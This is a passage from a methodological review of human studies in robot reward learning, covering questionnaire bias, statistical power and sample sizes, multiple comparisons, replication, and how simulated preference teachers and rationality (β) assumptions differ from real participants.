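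In the bed-bath study, participants recorded their ratings under ID numbers, which served as neutral names for the methods. It also helps if someone other than the method's inventor runs the session and if nobody watches participants fill in the forms.

Some people also tend to agree with any statement they read. Schrum and colleagues describe a survey in which 60% of people agreed with a statement and 60% agreed when the researchers reversed its wording. All eight items used by Dennler and colleagues describe the robot favourably, so this tendency may have raised the average scores. It probably did so for every method, because each participant rated all three. The differences between methods are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores, and an average of 5.5 out of 8 is weak evidence that people found the robot easy to teach. Mixing positive and negative statements is a common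 remedy, but reversed items can confuse people and make the scale less coherent.

Novelty can raise or lower a method's ratings. Seven of the eight people in the study by Vanc and colleagues had never controlled a robot with gestures. Two preferred gestures overall, while others complained that the system lost track of their hands. After a week of use, those who preferred gestures might have lost interest, and those who complained might have learned to keep their hands in view. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their single session does not show how people would adapt to shared control.

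### When people prefer a less accurate method

People can like a method that has learned the wrong reward, because they judge what they see and feel, and they can't see the weights the robot learns. The study by Dennler and colleagues shows how this could happen. Its 14 participants ranked motions chosen by three methods.

The first method, information gain, picks the motions whose ranking would reveal most about the person's weights. The second, CMA-ES, moves towards motions that the person has ranked highly, so the options improve but start to look alike. The new method, CMA-ES-IG, picks clearly different motions from the region that CMA-ES is moving towards. The table compares people's opinions with results from simulated users who had eight reward weights. Both simulated measures summarise performance over thirty rankings, and higher is better in every column.

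| Method | Ease of use (0–8) | Perceived adaptation (0–8) | Overall rank (0–2) | Simulated alignment | Simulated quality of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5.13 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 0.848 | −0.001 |
| CMA-ES | 4.87 | 4.69 | 0.89 | 0.834 | 0.688 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.50 | 5.18 | 1.48 | 0.828 | 0.746 |

People ranked the methods in the reverse order of their alignment in simulation. They significantly preferred CMA-ES-IG to both CMA-ES and information gain, and thought it adapted more. They also found it significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain.

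The last column suggests why. The motions chosen using information gain do not get better on average, so a person may see little sign of progress even as the estimate improves. Participants could press a button to see the robot's current best guess, but they spent much of their time looking at the options.

With eight weights, the differences in alignment are tiny, and they reverse with 32 weights, where CMA-ES-IG scored 0.517 and information gain 0.374. The robots in the user study had only four and six features, which is closer to the eight-weight case. The study is good evidence that people enjoyed using CMA-ES-IG more. But Dennler and colleagues did not score the accuracy of the rewards learned from participants, so CMA-ES-IG may have learned their preferences better, worse or equally well.

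Vanc and colleagues asked people which demonstration method was easiest and measured how well each method worked, though the robot replayed the demonstrations instead of learning a reward from them. Everyone who answered named hand guiding as the easiest. It also gave the best results for touching a point with a probe and for wrapping a cable. But when the robot had to pick up a peg and drop it in a bowl, it succeeded in 99.2% of replays of joystick demonstrations and 88.0% of replays of hand-guided ones. Each method had about 16 peg demonstrations, each normally replayed at least three times, so two poor demonstrations could account for the gap. Even so, people's answers about ease would have been a poor guide on their own to the best method for this task.

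People can also miss a difference altogether. In the study by Smith and colleagues, shared control made the arm's movement measurably less abrupt when participants began and ended a correction, but the smoothness ratings gave evidence that participants did not perceive a difference. Robots trained on corrections made with shared control also did better in three of four comparisons. The ratings accurately reflected what participants experienced, but they would have been a bad way to choose training data.

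Users' opinions are no less important than accuracy. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), which continues the work on CMA-ES-IG, argues that earlier research focused on the final result and neglected the process of teaching. If people find teaching the robot unpleasant, they may stop before it has learned much. Simulated users can't show whether people dislike the process or would want the robot at home.

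Most participants in Shankar and colleagues' study said they would be willing to use a robot that followed the rules derived from their comments. This shows that they found the proposed behaviour acceptable, but not that they would still use the robot after a month. Participants also left many comparisons unfinished, which is strong evidence that the exhaustive method was impractical for them.

The study did not compare the resulting robot behaviour across methods, partly because the comparisons were incomplete. It therefore supports the claim that free-form feedback was less tiring, but not that it captured people's preferences more accurately. A study could test accuracy by giving every method the same six minutes, enough for eight or nine comparisons at the participants' pace, and asking people to judge the resulting behaviour without knowing which method produced it.

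## What size of difference can ten to thirty participants detect?

A study in which twelve people each try two robot-teaching methods can reliably detect a difference only if about four in five people would score higher with the better method. With 25 people, the share falls to just over seven in ten. If each person tries only one method, the difference has to be about twice as large. Researchers can calculate these figures before recruiting anyone, using a power analysis.

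### P-values, effect size and power

Suppose participants teach a robot reward functions, which a team scores from 0 to 100, and the average score is 65 with a new method and 60 with an old one. People vary, so some gap would appear by luck even if the methods were equally good. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Because the calculation assumes that the methods are equal, a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean there is a 3% chance that they are.

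The usual effect size for comparing two averages is Cohen's d, the difference between them divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a five-point difference is d = 0.5. Many researchers call this a medium effect, but Hoffman and Zhao (2020) caution in *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* that the recommended labels are inconsistent across statistical tests.

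Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result if a difference of a given size exists. Most researchers aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a difference of that size.

With two separate groups of n people each, a t-test divides the difference between the averages by the random error in that difference. The result averages about d × √(n/2). For d = 0.5 and n = 64, this is 0.5 × √32 = 2.83. The result varies from study to study with a standard deviation of about 1, and it is significant above 1.98, so about 80% of studies would find a significant difference. *MOFU* (2025), a study of how lifelike people find the movements of a fluffy robot that expands and contracts, reports these figures. The researchers fell short of the 128 people they needed because their recruitment platform required equal numbers in every condition.

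Power drops quickly as groups get smaller. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues show in *Have I Got the Power?* (2022) that it is about 47.5% with 30 people per group. Hoffman and Zhao put it at 26% with 15 per group, so about three out of four such studies would miss a real medium effect.

### Two scores from each person

Most reward-learning studies can manage with fewer people because they use a within-subjects design. How much this helps depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between a person's two scores:

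d_z = d / √(2(1 − ρ))

The relevant effect size for a paired test is d_z, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

| Correlation between the two scores | d_z when d = 0.5 | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 15 |

Even with no correlation, the paired design needs 65 people instead of 128, because each person provides two scores. At a correlation of 0.5, the square root equals 1, so d_z equals d and 34 people are enough.

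In an example from Bartlett and colleagues, detecting an effect of d = 0.46 takes 152 people in two groups but only 40 in a paired design. The figure of 40 holds only if the correlation between each person's two scores is 0.5. At 0.2 the study would need 62 people, and at 0.8 it would need 17. A team seldom knows the correlation before its first study, so papers that report it would help later researchers.

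### What ten to thirty people can detect

The table shows the smallest effect that a study of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting. The third column converts d_z into the share of people who would score higher with the better method, assuming the differences are normally distributed.

| Participants in all | Smallest d_z if everyone tries both | Share who score higher with the better method | Smallest d with two separate groups |
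|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 84% | 2.02 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 81% | 1.80 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 75% | 1.32 |
| 25 | 0.58 | 72% | 1.17 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 70% | 1.06 |

Some differences between teaching methods are surely this large, especially if one of the methods barely works. But the largest study described so far found small ones. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. They took turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see, so their idea of what the robot knew kept going out of date. In one condition, the robot showed them a statement chosen to correct that idea. This improved the learned reward by d_z = 0.30 compared with no statement, and by 0.24 compared with a general summary of what the robot believed.

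A study with 12 people would have had about a 16% chance of detecting the larger effect, and one with 25 people about 30%. It takes 90 people to reach 80%. Even with 101 people, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 was only about two in three.

Preference counts need a different calculation. If people have no preference between two methods, twelve choices are like twelve coin tosses. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 79 have ten or more heads. Doubling that proportion to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.039 for a 10–2 split. The same calculation gives p = 0.146 for a 9–3 split. Both splits occurred in the recipe study by Malik and colleagues, so a single person's choice separated a significant result from a non-significant one. In the bed-bath study, seven out of eight people preferred the new controller, which gives p = 0.07.

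If three-quarters of all users preferred a new method, only 39% of twelve-person studies would produce a split of 10–2 or better in its favour. If nine in ten preferred it, 89% of such studies would produce that result.

### What goes wrong in small studies

A twelve-person study will miss a true d_z of 0.5 about two times in three, and a team may then abandon a method that works.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 12 people, a paired result is significant only if the observed d_z is above 0.64. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates a true effect of 0.5, and is at least twice as large as a true effect of 0.3. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It also misleads anyone who uses a published effect to plan the next study, since journals and conferences favour significant results.

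For the same reason, a larger share of the significant results are false. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, half of which have a true d_z of 0.5 and half of which have no effect. At the usual 0.05 threshold, 2.5 of the ideas with no effect will look significant on average. With 80% power, 40 of the real effects will also reach significance, so about 6% of the significant results are false. With 12 people per study, only about 17.5 of the real effects reach significance, and the false share rises to about 12.5%.

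A third mistake is to read a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods are equal. In *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter*, Esposito, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) had 15 blindfolded sighted people hold the handle of a four-legged robot guide dog as it led them up, down and around a slope. They varied how the robot's stiffness and damping changed with the slope. None of the settings significantly affected mental fatigue or frustration, and both averaged below 2 out of 5. The researchers concluded that the robot does not cause stress or fatigue, whatever the settings. The low averages are fair evidence that these walks weren't tiring, but 15 people are too few to show that the settings make no difference. The researchers are more careful about damping, saying that they need more participants to confirm that its effect is negligible.

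If 12 people produced exactly the same average score with two methods, the 95% confidence interval for d_z would still run from about −0.64 to 0.64, which includes effects that most teams would be glad to find. Larger studies can also lack power. *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?* (2025), a field study of how conversational agents should talk to groups, had 188 participants but only 63% power for the effect size its authors considered. They calculated that they needed 270 people and warned against treating their non-significant results as an absence of effects.

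### Many questions, one sample

Small studies often measure many things, since each extra question takes little time once a participant is in the room. But when there are no real effects, each test at the 0.05 threshold has a 5% chance of a false positive, and five independent tests have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues tested six hypotheses on twelve people: two about how well the robot learned and four about participants' opinions. If all six were false and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26%. The guide-dog study had six measures and three factors, which makes 18 tests, and the chance would be 60%. These percentages are rough because participants' answers are related. Someone who feels unsafe, for example, will probably also find the robot aggressive.

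The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Holm method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a result fails. Six of the 18 guide-dog tests had p-values below 0.05. Under either method, only the effect of the stiffness rule on how hard people pushed or pulled on the handle remains significant (p = 0.0004). Some of the other five effects may be real, since chance alone would produce only about one significant result in 18 tests, but it is impossible to tell which.

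Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small effects harder to detect. If a twelve-person study divides its significance threshold by six, the smallest d_z it can reliably detect rises from 0.9 to about 1.2. It is usually better to choose one or two main measures in advance and describe the rest as exploratory. The *ToM-2* study made only two planned comparisons for each of its two outcomes and applied the Holm method within each outcome.

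### Why extra runs are not extra people

A reward-learning study can generate almost unlimited data from a few people. Kharyal and colleagues, for example, trained a reward function and then a robot controller from each participant's ratings, and repeated this five times to account for randomness in the training. Eight people's ratings on one task would produce 40 trained controllers. But one person's careless ratings would harm all five of their controllers, so the five are not independent evidence about people.

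Say that scores vary as much between people as they do between training runs for the same person, with a variance of 1 in each case. The variance of the average over eight people with five runs each is then:

1/8 + 1/40 = 0.15

Treating the 40 results as 40 people would instead give a variance of 2/40 = 0.05. The standard error would be 0.22 when it should be 0.39, and the p-value would be much too small. The 40 runs give about as much precision as 13 people with one run each. No number of runs per person could bring the variance below 1/8.

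The same applies to repeated trials, individual answers and reward models. In the study by Cao and colleagues, five volunteers answered the questions for the training runs, and nobody answered them for the same run twice. Fresh answers for each run are better than one reused set, but these still reflect the tastes of only five people. Testing whether the algorithm learns from others would require more people, because more runs would only show how reliably it learns from those five.

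The two standard solutions are to average each person's results into one number per condition before testing and to use a mixed-effects model, as Merker and colleagues did in the mug study. Repetition still makes differences between conditions easier to see because it reduces the noise in each person's average, but it stops helping once most of the remaining variation is between people.

Sometimes the unit of analysis has to be a group rather than a person. The University of Chicago's *How Many Participants Should I Recruit?*, a guide to planning and analysing robot studies, describes an experiment in which three people and a robot discussed what to take into an imaginary survival situation. Group members influence each other, so the analysis counted each group of three as one data point.

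### How often researchers plan their samples

Bartlett and colleagues reviewed the papers from two conferences on human-robot interaction, held in 2019 and 2020. Of the 68 that reported experiments with people, five reported a power analysis, and only three had done it before collecting data. One of the three recruited 49 people, although its power analysis gave a required sample size of up to 250.

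In the neighbouring field of explainable AI, more than 88% of quantitative user studies gave no reason for their sample size, according to *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023).

Planning a sample size doesn't help much if the assumed effect is too large. Esposito and colleagues planned for a large effect, which required 12 people in their design, and recruited 15 because rank-based tests have somewhat less power. They classified most of the significant effects they found as small to medium, and concluded that future studies need more participants. Their sample-size calculation would have given about 28 people for a medium effect. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) assumed a medium effect, which required about 25 people with five measurements each. The researchers planned for 30 to allow for dropouts and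 wrong assumptions.

Other teams calculate power after the study. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (Campos and Adorno, 2024), 25 people reproduced colour sequences with the help of a small humanoid robot, which sometimes added gaze and facial expressions to its more explicit signals. The researchers simulated 1,000 new datasets from their estimates and counted how often the analysis would clearly support their hypotheses. This happened 0.5% of the time for errors in the easy task, 41% for errors in the difficult task, and 90.3% for how efficient the interaction felt in the difficult task, so a sample that is large enough for one measure can be far too small for another.

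These percentages should be read cautiously, however, because the simulations assume that the true effects resemble the estimated ones. Bartlett and colleagues criticise a simpler version of this practice, in which researchers put the observed effect into a power formula. The answer depends entirely on the p-value, so every non-significant result has low "observed power" and the calculation adds no information. The 0.5% partly reflects how little difference Campos and Adorno saw in the easy task. The smallest effect that the sample could have detected is more informative. *Bloom* (2025), a study of language-model support for changing people's behaviour, reports that its sample of 54 participants could detect paired effects of at least 0.39 and group differences of at least 0.78. Any reward-learning paper could report the effects its sample can detect in the same way.

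### Do the results hold up?

If many studies are underpowered, some published findings should fail to replicate. Leichtmann and colleagues examined nine meta-analyses of robot studies in *Crisis Ahead?* (2022). Four reported median sample sizes, which ranged from 21 to 37, and most of the effects were small to moderate.

There is less direct evidence, but it is worrying. Leichtmann and colleagues describe a team that doubted its own 42-person study and ran three larger ones, with 140, 200 and 396 people. None reproduced most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive. In another project, teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico repeated an experiment on how people share a task with a robot, and they did replicate a known effect from psychology. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports other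 failed replications, including one of the finding that people perform differently when a robot is present.

There are too few replications to estimate a failure rate, and the existing ones concern social reactions to robots. Reward-learning studies may replicate more reliably when they compare algorithms on a computed score, because a bad algorithm can fail with nearly every participant. Their questionnaires about ease and trust are much more like the studies that failed to replicate.

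### Would 64 people per condition be too many?

Hoffman and Zhao tell researchers to justify their sample size in advance, usually with a power analysis, and use 64 people per condition as their main example. Their primer is still used, for example as the main reading for *Lab 1*, a 2026 course exercise at the University of Chicago.

*Effect confirmed, patient dead* (Fischer, 2020) objects that such numbers almost rule out field studies. Many workplaces don't have 64 employees, and a school class has 20 to 30 children. In a shopping mall, so much else varies that researchers would have to record hundreds of encounters. Large laboratory studies are more feasible, but they attract people who like new technology and have free time. Fischer also doubts that replicability is the field's most pressing problem, because reactions to robots depend so heavily on the setting and the people that many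 results would not hold elsewhere anyway. Another reply, *The Power of Theory* (Trafton, Raymond and Khemlani, 2021), praises the primer and asks for more attention to theory, but does not dispute the sample sizes.

Fischer is right that recruiting more students reduces random error but doesn't make them more representative of, say, people with paralysis. But her argument doesn't justify using small studies to detect subtle differences. If reactions vary a lot between settings and people, a comparison needs more data. A field study with 20 people can show how a robot gets in the way on a hospital ward, but it can't show which of two similar algorithms nurses find easier to teach.

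The dispute is also less serious for reward learning than for robots in public places. The figure of 64 applies when each condition has a separate group of participants, and Hoffman and Zhao themselves suggest reducing it by having each participant try every condition. At two hours per session, 34 people take 68 hours, while 128 people would take 256. Running 34 people is demanding but possible, and several teams already come close to that number.

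Some field comparisons are feasible as well. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) used a large online video study to plan a real-world one, in which people would come across a robot that needs help. The real-world study would need 22 people to distinguish a robot that used both body language and speech from a plain one with 95% power, but 6,902 to distinguish body language alone from speech alone. These estimates assume that people react to the real robot much as they do to the video, but the gap between 22 and 6,902 is so large that the conclusion hardly depends on that assumption.

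### What a small team can do

A team that can recruit only 12 people can look for a large effect, for example by making the task harder, as the errors in Campos and Adorno's study suggest. It can also measure more precisely. In that study, the camera sometimes failed to detect a block that a participant had placed, which added time unrelated to the robot's communication. Campos and Adorno recommend fixing such problems before adding participants, since less noise means a larger d.

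Bartlett and colleagues accept underpowered studies when the right participants are scarce or the work prepares for a larger study, if researchers acknowledge the low power and word their conclusions cautiously. They also raise the ethical concern that such a study takes up vulnerable people's time and may teach researchers little. Calling a twelve-person study a "pilot" is reasonable when it checks whether people understand the interface, but less convincing when researchers still claim in the abstract that the new method is better.

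Pilots also give unreliable estimates of how many people the next study needs. If a pilot with 12 people finds a d_z of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.1. A follow-up would need only nine people if the true effect were at the top of this range, but the method would be slightly harmful if it were at the bottom. It is safer to choose a sample size that can detect the smallest difference that would matter to users.

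Studies should routinely report confidence intervals, which require no extra data. If 10 of 12 participants prefer a method, the 95% interval for the share of people who prefer it runs from 52% to 98%. Readers learn far more from this interval than from the phrase "significantly preferred".

Bayesian analysis lets researchers state how probable different effect sizes are, given the data and their earlier beliefs. Campos and Adorno report a 96.7% probability that adding gaze and expressions reduced errors in the difficult task by more than a negligible amount. This is more useful than "not significant", and later researchers can use the result as their starting point. Bayesian analysis doesn't remove the need for larger samples, though. Campos and Adorno's estimates from 25 people were imprecise, and they calculated that precise ones would take more than 100 participants for every measure.

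Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and tests before collecting data, doesn't increase power either, but it prevents them from choosing the most flattering of many analyses. That is especially tempting when a study has 12 people and 18 possible tests. Preregistration also discourages adding participants until the result becomes significant. A team that tests after 12 people and, if the result isn't significant, again after 24 has about an 8% chance of a false positive instead of 5%, unless it uses a stricter threshold for each test.

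Pooling data across labs is the only real solution to the shortage of participants. Three labs that each run 12 participants through the same paired study have 36 in total, enough to detect a d_z of 0.5. The labs need to use the same tasks and measures, and differences between their robots may add variation. Technical failures also add up. In the international replication, two of the three teams lost the data they needed for one of their hypotheses. Studies in which participants compare recorded motions should be the easiest to pool, because every lab can show the same clips and share a file of the answers.

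## How do real people's answers differ from those of simulated users?

Most simulated users make mistakes at random. Real people also repeat the same mistake, or judge the robot by something that the researchers' reward function leaves out. Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random mistakes but may not reduce the effect of these systematic differences, which push the answers in the same direction every time.

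Suppose a person's true weights are −2 for each point of the path above the laptop and −1 for each unit of length. The robot keeps asking about a detour that avoids one point above the laptop and adds one unit of length, so the detour is better by 1. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 will choose it 73% of the time.

A second person has the same weights, but the camera angle makes each extra unit of length look like three. The detour seems worse by 1 to this person, so they choose it only 27% of the time. The table shows the range in which the share of detour choices would fall in about 95% of studies.

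| Number of answers | Random error only | Random error and a misleading camera angle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 53–93% | 7–47% |
| 2,000 | 71–75% | 25–29% |

After 2,000 answers, the method's estimates are precise for both people but correct only for the first. The second estimate has the wrong sign, so the robot will carry coffee over the laptop to save one unit of length. Assuming a different β doesn't correct the sign, because under the Boltzmann rule people choose the better option more than half the time at any positive β, so a share of 27% always implies that the detour is worse.

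### The standard simulated teachers

Many of the error models in current papers come from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons of short clips. Earlier work often used an ideal teacher that always picked the clip with the higher reward. The benchmark adds five teachers, each of which differs from the ideal one in one way.

| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
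|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Follows the Boltzmann rule | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Gives the end of the clip more weight | Each earlier step counts 10% less |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, but sometimes gives the opposite answer | 10% of answers |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both clips are poor | A reward threshold |
| Equal | Calls it a tie if the rewards are close | A reward threshold |

Of the teachers that give wrong answers, only the myopic one is wrong systematically. It makes no random errors, but it undervalues the early steps of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and a step 20 places before the end counts only 12% as much as the final one.

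Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from simulated teachers that skipped questions or declared ties, and on the harder walking task these teachers were even more useful than one that answered perfectly. Both algorithms often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers.

Random errors can also lead a method to learn the wrong reward if they don't follow the pattern it assumes. The mistake teacher picks the better path 90% of the time, whether the difference is large or small. A method that assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 interprets 90% as a reward difference of 2.2. Suppose one question offers a detour that avoids one point above the laptop for one extra unit of length, and another offers a detour that avoids three points for the same extra length. With enough answers, the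 method infers that each detour is better by 2.2. The only weights that fit are 0 for the laptop and +2.2 for length, so the robot would ignore the laptop and prefer long paths. More varied questions would reduce the error.

The simulated teacher's settings matter as much as the type of error, and a few percentage points of error, chosen by the researchers, can determine whether a method looks usable. In Cao and colleagues' simulated button-pressing task, a 50-step clip can earn up to 500 points. At β = 1, the stochastic teacher answers correctly 99.3% of the time when two clips differ by only 5 points, so it is almost an ideal teacher. The mistake teacher is much harder to learn from. An existing method pressed the button in 16% of trials with 10% of labels flipped, and in only 2.3% with 15% flipped. The version of their own method that did best at the 10% level, which starts from a rough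 hand-written reward, fell from 98.8% to 46%.

These teachers are still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, a 2026 paper, uses all five error types to make its 30 scripted users more realistic and leaves testing with real people to future work. For each label, the program picks one of the five types at random. This dilutes short-sightedness, the only systematic bias among the five, because no scripted user is consistently short-sighted. The errors change 16% of the labels at the lower setting and 28% at the higher one.

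### What the teachers leave out

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each simulated teacher may not exactly model real people, and suggest combining several errors to create more complex teachers. These combinations would still leave out some common human behaviour.

The simulated teachers' standards never change during a session. People get tired, and they may become stricter as the robot improves. Kharyal and colleagues' method lets rating categories split and merge during training, partly to handle this kind of shift.

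People also use rating scales differently. The eight participants in the same paper could choose how many categories to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in a category. In the paper's comparable experiments with simulated ratings, every category contained the same number of clips.

People's beliefs about the robot can also affect their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. For example, someone who trusts a robot arm to pass close to a vase may prefer the short path, while someone who doubts its precision may prefer the detour, even if both have the same reward weights. The standard simulated teachers have no such beliefs, because they only add up the rewards in each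 clip.

### The cost of trusting people too much

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a method assumes the wrong β. Many papers set β to 1 or another convenient value for every kind of feedback, but a person may be much more reliable when choosing between two paths than when demonstrating one with an awkward controller.

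Suppose a method starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the detour is better by 1 and that it is worse by 1. The first is true, but three of the person's first five answers are slips. After these answers, the true hypothesis has a probability of 48% if the method assumes β = 0.1, 27% if β = 1, and 0.7% if β = 5. A robot that acts at this point will be wrong in all three cases, but it will assign over 99% probability to the wrong hypothesis only if β = 5.

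Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. After a wrong choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the method assumes. They therefore recommend a low estimate of β when the right value is uncertain. This advice is sensible up to a point, but at β = 0 every reward fits equally well and the method learns nothing. In their simulations, underestimating β did little harm to the robot's behaviour but made the learned weights less accurate.

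The alternative is to fit β to data. The researchers give a person a known reward function, collect feedback, and find the β that makes this feedback most likely. They tested this in a 10-by-10 grid with four tile colours, each with its own reward. They fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback and then tried to infer an unknown reward from only five. For simulated users who followed the Boltzmann rule, the fitted value worked about as well as the true one.

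They then simulated three biases that no value of β reproduces exactly. A myopic user undervalues later rewards, an extremal user concentrates on the most intense moments, and an optimistic user overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β improved learning from myopic and extremal users' demonstrations, but not from optimistic users' demonstrations. For a user who was both myopic and extremal, the average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the method was given the exact biases. On this scale, 0 is ideal behaviour and 1 is no better than random.

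The fitted β is a general measure of how much less weight to give unreliable demonstrations. Myopic users had similar fitted values whatever reward they were pursuing, so a value fitted on one task was useful in the next. Optimistic users' values varied more, and when the optimism was strong, no reward function explained their behaviour well. When myopia was extreme, the reward was hard to identify because all the candidates explained the demonstrations about equally well.

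These gains came from learning with only five pieces of feedback, when caution matters most. A lower β makes a method learn more slowly from biased answers, but it doesn't correct the bias, as the laptop example shows.

### Seven people and two kinds of feedback

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58, who each received at least $15 for about 45 minutes. Participants saw five reward functions, one at a time, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. They could practice as much as they wanted beforehand.

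The researchers made the demonstrations difficult. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key. The comparisons were easy because participants had no time limit and could see a count of how long each path spent on each colour.

For each reward function, the team fitted β to the participant's feedback on the other four and then tried to recover the fifth. They compared this with assuming β = 1:

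| Feedback used for learning | Fitted β compared with β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Whichever type the method expects to be more informative | Better | 0.0001 |

The last result was the strongest because β also affects which kind of feedback the method requests. A skilled demonstrator reveals a lot by picking one path out of all the possible ones, but an unreliable demonstrator often picks a path that reveals little. A comparison can limit the choice to two informative options. A method that wrongly treats people as good demonstrators will therefore keep requesting demonstrations when comparisons would be more useful.

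The study is good evidence that one default β can be a poor choice when two kinds of feedback differ greatly in difficulty. But the researchers created that difference, so the study doesn't show how large it is with real robots. The 35 trials also came from only seven people, with five reward functions each, yet the researchers calculated their error bars from all 35. If they also based their statistical tests on all 35, the p-values are probably too small.

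The conditions were also favourable for fitting, because the values came from the same person, in the same session, on the same kind of grid. The calibration required people to pursue a reward function the researchers gave them, and they may be more or less consistent about their own preferences. Ghosal and colleagues say that how to obtain β in practice is an open question, and suggest that a method could estimate β and the unknown reward together.

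### Do people add up rewards or judge decisions?

Even with the right β, a method can be wrong about what people are comparing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the regret rule that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow, as an alternative to the usual rule based on collected reward. When actions have predictable results, regret is:

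regret = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)]

V is the most reward that the robot could still earn from a given position. Suppose a delivery van loses a point for each ordinary move and gets 50 for the move that reaches its destination. Ten moves away, V is 41. In one clip the van makes two moves towards the destination, and in another it makes two moves away. It collects −2 in both. The first clip ends where V is 43, so its regret is 41 − (−2 + 43) = 0. The second ends where V is 39, so its regret is 4. Someone who only adds up rewards would be indifferent, while someone who judges by regret would prefer the first clip 98% of the time at β = 1.

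Knox and colleagues tested the two rules in the same kind of delivery game as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. On its 10-by-10 map, each move lost one point, or two on brick road. Roadblocks took away a point, and hitting a sheep ended the game with a loss of 50. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules with points presented as amounts of money, played practice rounds, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The team removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

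The table shows how well each rule predicted held-out answers. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability that the rule gave to a person's actual answer.

| Rule | Loss (lower is better) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Reward collected | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicts people's answers better than the other rule, but neither predicts them very well. Some of the error is unavoidable because participants could say that two clips were equally good, and no rule can predict those answers better than chance. The rest suggests that people made many mistakes or judged the clips in some other way.

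The choice of rule also affected what the algorithm learned. The team divided the answers into smaller sets and learned a reward function from each. With sets of about 18 to 91 answers, the regret rule led to near-optimal driving more often than the rule based on collected reward. With 181 or more, both rules always led to near-optimal driving. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the rule based on collected reward, and without them that rule led to worse driving than random moves. A robot can still behave well when researchers make an incorrect assumption about people, but its success may then depend on which questions they ask.

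The usual rule has another problem that more data can't solve. Suppose the reward for an ordinary move changes from −1 to +1. Two clips with the same number of ordinary moves gain the same amount, so someone who adds up rewards would give the same answer as before, and comparing such clips can't distinguish the two reward functions. But with the +1 reward, a robot can earn more by driving around forever than by reaching its destination. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret rule avoids this problem if the method has unlimited answers that follow the rule.

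Their human evidence comes from a grid game whose rewards participants had learned in advance. To judge by regret, people need some idea of the best available move. The team deliberately made the best move hard to work out from most positions, and regret still predicted people's answers better. Regret might predict less well for a robot arm with many joints, where a newcomer may not know which movements are possible.

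### When people agree with each other but not with the reward

In one kind of comparison, most volunteers in the window-opening study by Cao and colleagues preferred the clip with less built-in reward. That reward depends only on how close the hand is to the window's handle and how close the handle is to its target position, so it doesn't penalize clumsy movements that make progress.

A simulated teacher with this reward function would treat the volunteers' choice as an error. But it is unlike a randomly flipped label, because most of them made the same choice, apparently for the same reason. Asking more people and taking the majority answer would remove occasional slips but make a shared preference like this one even clearer.

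In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected crowdsourced labels for three simulated movement tasks. Training only on examples where people largely agreed did not meaningfully improve performance. Perhaps this filtering removes accidental errors but keeps the preferences people share, although it also leaves less training data.

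Answers that depart from the built-in reward can even help a robot learn. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers asked people to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot was standing upright. The robot earned more of the built-in reward when trained on people's answers than when trained on simulated ones, apparently because staying upright helped it learn the task.

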